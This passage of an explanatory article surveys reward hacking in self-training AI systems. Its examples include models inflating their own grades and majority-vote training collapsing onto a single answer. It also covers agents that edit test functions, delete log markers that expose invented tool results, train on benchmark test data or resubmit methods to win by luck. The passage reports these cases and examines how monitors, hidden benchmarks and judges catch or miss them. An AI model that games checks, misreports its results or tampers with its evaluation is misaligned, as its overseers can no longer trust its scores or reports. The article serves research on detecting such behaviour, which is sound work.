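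The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, a response containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average response to get a heart. If that still held, raising the share of such responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe. So there was no sign of a problem in the heart data, but that doesn't mean users liked the goodbyes.

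The newest experiment suggests that users' reactions are a more reliable training signal when they contain a clear verdict. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small language models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. A separate frozen model selected these attempts based on the users' reactions. In a shopping task, the users knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. One version of the frozen model counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five agents trained with it collapsed after the first night. A later version checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five agents trained with that version did nearly as well for two weeks as agents trained on the true outcomes, but then slowly got worse, apparently because they had too few examples.

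Kongsilp also tried customer-service tasks in which customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for faults that a programmer notices and reacts to before Cursor calculates the reward, provided the reaction gets into the training data. That could include a function that crashes at once, but not a security hole that nobody finds until a month after the agent has received its reward. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback less often, but on a complete piece of work. That should expose some faults that a quick look at one edit would miss.

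### Who gains from the reward

A copy of Composer gains nothing by writing a broken tool call, because its session is over by the time Cursor has turned user sessions into an update. The update goes into the next version, where the broken call's only effect is to make more broken calls likely.

The same is true of ordinary training, including Composer 2's simulated training. Cursor can replace the weights in the middle of an attempt, but the new weights reflect the rewards for other attempts, because the current attempt has no score yet.

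Who gains matters mainly if a model plans ahead. A model that cares only about the user's current request has no reason to influence the update. A reward-seeker might want a high score that it will never see. An influence-seeker might care about the next version if it regards that version as a continuation of itself, and under Cursor's cycle it could affect that version within hours. Nobody has shown that Composer has either goal.

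A developer looking for this kind of tampering should compare successive versions, because a single broken call looks like an ordinary mistake. If broken calls become more common on hard tasks from one version to the next, while staying rare on easy ones, training is probably rewarding them.

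## Checking models that grade their own training answers

Collecting users' reactions takes time, and writing answer keys costs money. Self-training avoids both by using rewards or labels the model produces. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it may also be the only option for problems no person can solve. But the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so training can raise the grades without improving the answers.

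A model's grade inflation is the gap between the score it gives itself and its true performance. If a model gives its answers an average grade of 0.9 and 60% of them are correct, its grade inflation is 0.3. Measuring this requires questions with known answers that the training program never uses.

### Why the top grade always wins

The proof by Africa and Ting that a self-grading agent does best by always giving itself the top grade is only a few lines long. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

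1. Some action $a_w$ brings a reward of 1 whatever the state of the world.
2. Honest work brings an average reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can always choose $a_w$.

If $\gamma$, which discounts later rewards, is below 1, an agent that chooses $a_w$ at every step collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

No plan can beat this, because no reward is above 1. Now suppose the agent does one step of honest work and afterwards does whatever earns the most. Its total is at most

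$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

For a model that grades itself, $a_w$ means writing "1" as the grade. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so gibberish graded 1 gets the same reward as a perfect answer graded 1. The proof describes the best possible behaviour under these rules, but it doesn't establish whether training will produce that behaviour, or whether the model will neglect the task if it does.

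### Separating the grade from the reward

Africa and Ting tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
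|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grade set its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in the control. Training updated the model on the summary and the grade together, so it also made poor summaries followed by high grades more likely. That may be why Llama's summaries ended up worse than the control's.

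Grade inflation in the Selfgrade arrangement reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work looks less rewarding on an ambiguous task, so the model starts inflating its grades sooner. Another, simpler reason to expect a difference is that a grade can't exceed 1, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

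Mistral kept 75% accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades, probably because it could already add and the training didn't penalise correct answers. Africa and Ting think more capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward, but correct answers earned no reward in this setup.

Separating the grade from the reward solved part of the problem. In the Honest arrangement, inflation was close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, but it was still about 0.55 on summaries. So about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries depended on the grade being the reward. Because the reward ignores the grade in this arrangement, the model has no incentive to inflate the grade or to make it accurate.

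Some of the 0.55 inflation may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They used ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score far below 1. If a model gave a decent summary 0.75 and its ROUGE score were 0.20, the model would appear to inflate its grade by 0.55.

A developer could also accidentally reconnect the grade to a reward channel by using it to decide which version of the model to release. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understood this might inflate its grades to influence the decision. They did not test for this, and their models were probably too small to provide much evidence about it.

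### Letting the model vote on the answer

A training program can also get a reward out of the model without asking for a grade. Shafayat and colleagues use a majority vote, in a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. Each training step goes like this:

1. The program picks 16 mathematics problems and has the current model write 32 solutions to each.
2. It compares the final answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct.
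3. Solutions that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The program updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next solutions.

Suppose 14 of a model's 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 12, ten give 15, and the rest give various other answers. The 14 solutions earn the reward even if the right answer is 15. The method can still work because the answers a model gives more often are more likely to be right, at least at the start of training.

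Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a training site for mathematics competitions. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Training on true answers kept slowly improving the model.

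The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. All 32 solutions agreed, so each earned a reward of 1. A model in this state is also hard to fix with the same method, because equal rewards leave the weights unchanged.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), shows an odder version of the same collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, they gave it a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole, got the correct answer of 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived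 the right formula and again answered 0. It earned the full reward both times because all its other attempts had also ended in 0.

So the model could still do the chemistry, but because of training, its final answer no longer followed from its working. Someone who compared the two would notice this at once. The comparison would be less useful for the DAPO run, where the working itself had become incoherent.

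This behaviour is closer to tampering than to specification gaming. The program counts the votes correctly, but the votes also determine which answer is marked correct, so a model that changes its votes changes the standard it has to meet. A single solution can't do this with one vote in 32, but a training update can, because all the votes come from the same weights. A reward-seeking model that knew about the vote might also deliberately settle on a fixed answer because that would be easiest for its other attempts to match. Neither group reports evidence of this, and selection during training is enough to explain what they saw.

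### How one problem drifts

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out how a majority vote changes the weights on average. Take the toy model from earlier, whose single weight $w$ sets the probability $p$ that it answers 51 rather than 41. The program samples three answers and gives a reward of 1 to each one in the majority. Ding shows that the average change in $w$ is proportional to

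$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The table shows this calculation for $p = 0.6$. The gradient is +0.40 for an answer of 51 and −0.60 for an answer of 41. The change in $w$ is the average of reward times gradient over the three answers.

| Sampled answers | How often this happens | Change in $w$ | Frequency × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 51s | 0.216 | +0.40 | +0.086 |
| Two 51s, one 41 | 0.432 | +0.27 | +0.115 |
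| One 51, two 41s | 0.288 | −0.40 | −0.115 |
| Three 41s | 0.064 | −0.60 | −0.038 |
| Total | 1 | | +0.048 |

The formula gives the same result, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the model will tend to answer 51 more often. If $p$ starts at 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048, and the model shifts towards 41 at the same rate. The calculation doesn't use the right answer. Subtracting the average reward from each reward, as most training programs do, reduces these numbers to two-thirds of their size but doesn't change their signs.

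For a single problem, majority voting reinforces the answer the model already gives most often, which helps if that answer is right. But a model that usually answers 51 to one problem and 68.4 grams to another should become more likely to give those answers, so this effect can't explain why it would end up answering 0 to everything.

### Why more problems can make it worse

Ding's explanation is that different problems share weights. In the simplest version, two numbers added together determine how strongly the model prefers one answer to problem $i$:

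$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of $v$'s effect. In a language model, $v$ could be a general tendency to give short answers or to favor a particular number.

Suppose the problems are yes-or-no questions, and the model answers yes to half of them with probability 0.6 and to the other half with probability 0.4. The drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in $v$. Now suppose chance moves $v$ a little towards yes and the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.42. The drifts are now about +0.057 and −0.039. Their average is positive, so $v$ moves further towards yes.

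If the model is already confident, the opposite happens. Starting from 0.9 and 0.1, a nudge to 0.91 and 0.11 gives drifts of about +0.067 and −0.076, which together push $v$ back. The behavior switches at probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21.

Training makes the model more confident about each problem, so every problem eventually leaves the range in which the imbalance grows. But with $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only one $N$th of the training, while every problem contributes to $v$. A larger set keeps problems uncertain for longer, which gives the shared leaning more time to take over. Ding derives the number of problems at which it wins:

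$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^\star / F(a)\right]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance at the start, $F(a)$ is the drift at the model's starting confidence $a$, and $F^\star$ is the largest possible drift, about 0.096. In simulations where $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the model started about 62% sure of each preferred answer, the threshold was 536 problems. Increasing $\lambda$ eightfold, the full range Ding tried, cut the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60.

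Experiments on language models show a similar dependence on the number of problems. Ding, He and colleagues (2026) found that self-rewarded training was stable on up to 128 problems and consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. The formula was built to explain that result, so the result isn't an independent test of it.

Ding did run a separate test on a small network, which had to determine whether three digits added up to more than three others. A version designed to have no shared leaning never collapsed, but it began to collapse when Ding added one back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The formula was less successful at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. One with an estimated risk of zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding has not yet tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

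A developer who looks only for repeated answers can miss other failures. When Ding gave the same network a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common overall, it stopped giving the same answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because it became confident in a different pattern that had nothing to do with the sums.

### How wrong votes can teach the right thing

Shared weights can also help the method. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares the update that majority voting produces with the update that true answers would have produced from the same solutions. On five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error.

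The reason is that a problem's own label hardly affects what the model learns about that problem. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, each problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in its own answers, and the other problems accounted for the rest. The first batch used to train Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. The researchers estimated that the update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

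Whether the wrong labels do harm depends on whether their errors are similar. If 256 errors of equal size all push the weights in the same direction, their sum is 256 times as large as one error, but if their directions are unrelated, most of the pushes cancel and the sum is only about 16 times as large. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from random rewards, while the useful part of the update had a common direction.

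They also reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, which did not change the update's direction. Then they reversed the same share based on length, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between this update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the training would have made the model slightly worse.

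Training on votes helps on problems the model never trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new random samples alone would have changed.

Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on votes. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the original model's majority answer was right 74.7% of the time. After 20 steps, this had risen to 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true answers. Grade inflation had also begun in the run trained on votes, where the gap between the vote reward and real accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. In the run trained on true answers, the gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10.

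These results are compatible with the collapse on DAPO, because Wilson and colleagues' run may have ended before a collapse would have started. Their model had seen 20 batches of 256 problems, or 5,120 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 batches of 16, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The two runs used different models and made very different numbers of updates, so these totals are only roughly comparable. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from different steps pointed very slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of an error shared across problems, which a bigger batch doesn't cancel.

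### Stopping the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which requires true answers for only a small set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and tested the model on them during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at almost the same step as accuracy on the other tests, so a developer who saved the weights at that point would keep nearly all of the gain.

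They also took the votes once, from the original model, and used them as a fixed answer key. A model that starts answering 0 to everything then loses reward, because it can no longer change the key. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes.

Others have had less success with fixed votes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the update that true answers would give. Fixed labels also can't improve as the model does.

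*Co-rewarding*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), proposes two methods that fall in between. In the first, another model rewords each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights move about 1% of the way towards the current model's weights at each step at first, and much less later.

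The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K is a set of relatively easy word problems.

| Source of the reward | Correct on MATH-500 | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% |

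Rewording the questions prevented a collapse on another training set, MATH, but not on DAPO. It makes a shared wrong answer harder to reach, but a model can still answer 0 to both versions of a question. Training with the teacher stayed stable on both sets. If the model suddenly starts answering 0, the teacher keeps voting for the old answers for a while, so the model loses reward. However, a teacher that follows the model could pick up an error that grows slowly enough. On the harder test, neither method did as well as training on true answers.

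The choice of problems also matters. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, going through it three times, and the model did not collapse. It did about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Ding's theory predicts that training only on easy problems should help, because there are fewer of them and the model starts out more confident about them.

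Rahman and colleagues found that voting helped only models that already had extra training in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed the same or got worse. Voting did help the base version after they trained it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning, and it helped much more when they also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that. Training it on the final solutions without the reasoning did not work. They had noticed earlier that Llama often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. A developer could check for this before letting a model vote on its own answers.

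### When the system in use updates itself

Majority voting needs no answer key, so a system can also use it on the questions that people bring to it. TTRL, mentioned earlier, does this. Wilson and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were right more often on average than its 64-answer majority had been before, so it had done more than memorise the outcome of its first votes. Wilson and colleagues also cite newer methods that supplement the vote with other signals, including one that uses tools to verify answers during this kind of training.

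Shafayat and colleagues likewise used their own method to train the model on a test's questions before it answered them. They compared the result with a majority vote among 32 answers, which changes no weights. Training did modestly better, and its advantage was greater on larger tests.

There was no collapse on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. By the end, the model gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the small number of problems prevented collapse. They think the model soon settled on an answer to each one, so all its solutions earned the same reward and the updates shrank towards zero before training could push it towards a single answer for all the problems.

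A service open to the public would not have this protection. If a mathematics tutor trained itself every night on the questions students asked that day, new questions would keep arriving, so the updates would never die away. This is closer to DAPO than to a competition with 30 problems. The tutor's reward would rise if it began giving every student the same answer, and students' complaints would not lower the reward unless the operator had made them part of it.

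The operator could restore the original weights every morning, which would stop errors from building up but would also erase what the tutor had learned. Otherwise the operator has to watch for a collapse. Several warning signs can be checked without an answer key: a sudden jump in the reward, a sudden change in how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and the same final answer appearing under unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues also saw responses become much shorter when majority voting failed. A check for repeated answers would have missed the failure of Ding's network, which settled on a balanced but meaningless pattern. The operator should therefore also keep a few hundred questions with known answers and go back to the last good version if accuracy on them drops. The weights must stay fixed while the tutor answers these questions, because otherwise it will train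 on its own votes about them and they will no longer be an independent check.

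## Checking agents that fine-tune models or rewrite their own code

The operator of the mathematics tutor decided how it would train. Some developers now leave that decision to an agent. They give a frozen agent a small model to fine-tune, or a copy of its own program to improve, and keep the results that score highest. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as a new set of training examples.
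2. It trains the model or edits the program.
3. An evaluator scores the result.
4. A selection rule picks what to keep, and the next round starts from there.

An agent can cheat wherever it can write to something that affects the score. Three systems differ in how much of this access they give the agent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had agents train small models to do well on a chosen benchmark. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents invent training methods that make other models less deceptive or less sycophantic.

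| What affects the score | PostTrainBench | Darwin Gödel Machine | Automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent chooses it | No training takes place | The agent chooses it, but a monitor must approve |
| Code | The agent writes the training code | The agent rewrites its own program | The agent writes the training code, but a monitor must approve |
| Evaluation | The agent has the scoring script and an instruction not to edit it | In one experiment, the researchers hid the scoring code | A separate evaluator runs it and returns only scores |
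| Records that a checker reads | The agent's scripts and comments | Logs from the agent's program | The agent's code, reasoning and description of its method |
| Selection | The agent picks which model to submit | A fixed rule picks which agent to build on | The highest score leads |

### Ten hours to improve a model

In PostTrainBench, each agent got one of four base models, one of seven benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single powerful chip, but no training data or starter code. The rules banned training on the test questions, editing the scoring script and submitting a model that the agent had not trained from the supplied base model. The agent could check its score by running the scoring script while it worked.

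The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' finished versions of the models averaged 51.1%. Some of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to format their answers correctly, because the models reached 18.1% without fine-tuning when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 44.8% for the official version.

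In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score and another submitted a model it had downloaded. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and had a language model check the code from every run for cheating. If it found any, the run got the untrained model's score.

In a later batch of agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, which means training on test material. Some agents loaded the test set directly. Others copied questions into data they labelled as synthetic, or wrote examples aimed at the questions their model had got wrong. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up after repeated failures and submitted the official model, which it acknowledged in a comment in its script.

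Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. Opus had only 12 HumanEval runs, so it cheated in two-thirds of them unless the judge flagged a run twice. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating, since Opus was both the best agent and the one flagged most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and the judge never flagged it, while two much weaker agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, both cheated.

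Some violations look more like mistakes. The public copy of BFCL, a test of whether models can call tools correctly, labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but it did so at about seven hours. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the agent's context window by then.

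In one of the paper's main results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version of that model. The mislabelled data involved the same agent and benchmark, so the reliability of this result depends on the reliability of the judge that cleared the run.

### A program that edits itself

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark. It starts with a frozen model and a simple program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed rule picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few modified copies. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its program. The new agent takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it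 still works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%. That gain is nearly a third smaller, although nobody reports any cheating in that run. An agent selected for its score on 50 tasks is likely to have suited those tasks or been lucky on them.

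Most of the improvement was real. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, without having been tested on it before. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the selected agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. A trick that worked only on one benchmark's scoring would not have carried over like this. The agents' changes were also sensible, such as editing single passages instead of overwriting whole files. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the agent selected on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

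In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the model it ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had a marker added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the marker appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding such inventions and using real tools.

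Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had partly fixed the fault. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2, apparently by deleting the markers. The Decoder reports that in some cases the system did this instead of solving the problem. Without markers, the check found nothing even if the model was still inventing results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents that could see it gamed the score more often. Hiding it did not help here, because the agent changed the log that the code checked and left the code alone. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with the inputs. The log came from the program the agent was supposed to rewrite, so a record kept by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, would have been harder to alter.

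*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or its rule for picking agents. If an agent could edit that rule too, it could favour its own offspring without raising any score.

### Who gains from an inflated score

The agent that deleted the markers gained nothing from it, because its weights were frozen and the score went to the new agent. The rule for picking agents even makes a parent slightly less likely to be picked again once it has another offspring.

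The new agent did benefit, in that the rule became more likely to build on it. The chance of being picked is roughly proportional to the score, so an agent that scores 2 is about 1.2 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 1.67 and has the same number of offspring. The new agent's offspring start from a program without markers, so they can also score well without fixing the fault. This is a complete reward channel because the score affects which versions of the program survive and produce offspring, even though no weights change.

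Whether this is wireheading depends on what counts as the agent. A single agent in the archive doesn't control its own reward. The whole line of descent comes closer to doing so, since it has a perfect score, keeps it by disabling the check, and is no longer under any pressure to fix the fault. But there is no sign that any agent in the line planned this. An agent told to raise a score made an edit that raised it, and the selection process then favored that agent for its higher score.

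Contamination in PostTrainBench is further from wireheading. The agent breaks a rule to raise another model's score, and that score doesn't train the agent. Since the test still works as designed, this is specification gaming, or ordinary cheating. The agent was told to get the highest performance it could, which explains the behavior without assuming that it wants reward for itself.

That could change if developers train agents on this kind of work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a system that generates such tasks and collects agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train the underlying model to do them. If a developer trained on the highest-scoring attempts without catching the contaminated ones, the next agent would learn to contaminate.

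Deleting a marker doesn't change what the next version is trying to do, so it isn't goal rewriting either. Anthropic's automated researchers are a better example, because their task is to change another model's behaviour. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic authorised this rewriting, but an agent with its own aims could use the same position to pass them on, and a high score would not rule that out. The score came from Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit.

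### Training a model that can edit its tests

The outcome is much worse when the score trains the same model that can alter the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems. A program scored 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt did not suggest it.

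The models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but mostly failed because their own programs could not pass the new tests. For a while they went back to trying to solve the problems, but the problems were hard and their solutions seldom worked. After about 25 training steps, the models returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing.

If honest programs always compile and pass the tests 15% of the time, they earn an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95. A working rewrite of the tests earns 3.5 every time. Honest work can never beat that on average, but a model that earns enough from it may not rewrite the tests often enough to find a version that works. On easier problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept working honestly for the whole run, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B still ended up cheating. When Wu and Tang let fewer correct solutions count towards each update, both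 models turned to rewriting the tests sooner.

| Model | Could it edit the tests in training? | Edits the tests when given the chance afterwards | Solves new problems when it can't edit the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang's remedy reduces the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activity resembles its activity when it reads about taking shortcuts. With this remedy, Phi-4-mini edited the tests 24.9% of the time and solved 12.0% of the problems. That is a large improvement but worse than never giving the model access, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler.

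### What hidden tests catch

The automated alignment researchers worked under tighter controls than the agents in PostTrainBench. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions, and nobody told them which further benchmark would test the result. That benchmark's data was stored under a separate user account, where only the evaluator could read it.

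For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 62% but the geometric mean is only 34%. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works on only one benchmark.

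The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to the hidden benchmark, so it does catch methods that are too narrow. Because the researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit with Petri, Petri is the more independent test of those methods. In the audit, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every kind of misbehaviour.

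A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three.

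The rate for Opus 4.6 in PostTrainBench was 14%, but the models and tasks were different, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. The 2.4% also counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so it was judging agents that ran on the same model. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Even in an honest search, luck can inflate the best score, just as it can with resubmission. Suppose 150 methods all deserve a score of 60, and chance typically moves each measurement by about 5 points. The best of the 150 will then score about 73. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason not to read too much into the agents' win over 28 human researchers, who had their ideas scored without being allowed to revise them. A hidden benchmark mostly removes the problem, because a method that was lucky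 on one set of questions is no more likely than the others to be lucky on another set.

### What protected code and contamination checks miss

Keeping the scoring code out of reach prevents the kind of cheating that Wu and Tang studied but, as the deleted markers show, it doesn't protect what the code reads. In a milder case from PostTrainBench, Gemini 3 Pro had trained a model on the wrong conversation format. Gemini left the scoring script alone but changed the trained model's description so that the script would use that format. It mentioned the change in its final message, and a reasonable person might see it as a repair.

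Protected code can also have faults. In early 2025, Sakana AI, which also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a system that writes faster code for graphics chips and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that some of the code was bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. A Twitter user discovered this by examining the published code.

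PostTrainBench's benchmarks are public and its agents have internet access, so it cannot hide the questions and relies on contamination checks instead. The judge can recognise a test set that an agent loads by name, and some agents made cheating easier to spot by writing comments that explained what they were doing. Indirect copying is harder to find. Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval, and someone reading the code would notice this only if they knew where the dataset came from. Rank and colleagues accept that the judge may miss cheating and may flag honest runs.

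A judge that misses some cheating can still leave it worthwhile. Suppose an untrained model scores 10, honest training brings it to 30 and training on the test brings it to 70. If the judge catches a share $q$ of the cheating and resets those runs to 10, cheating earns an average of

$$70(1-q) + 10q = 70 - 60q$$

This is above 30 unless $q$ is more than two-thirds. A developer who keeps only the best result needs a much better judge, because if one case in a hundred runs went undetected, the developer would keep that one.

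None of these safeguards detects harm to abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that made its model significantly worse. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten models had become worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The instruction test had only 200 questions, so a model could lose about 11 points before the evaluator rejected it. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if all of them were, the probability of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because several runs started from the same model. The methods probably damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, and a test with more questions could have measured by how much.

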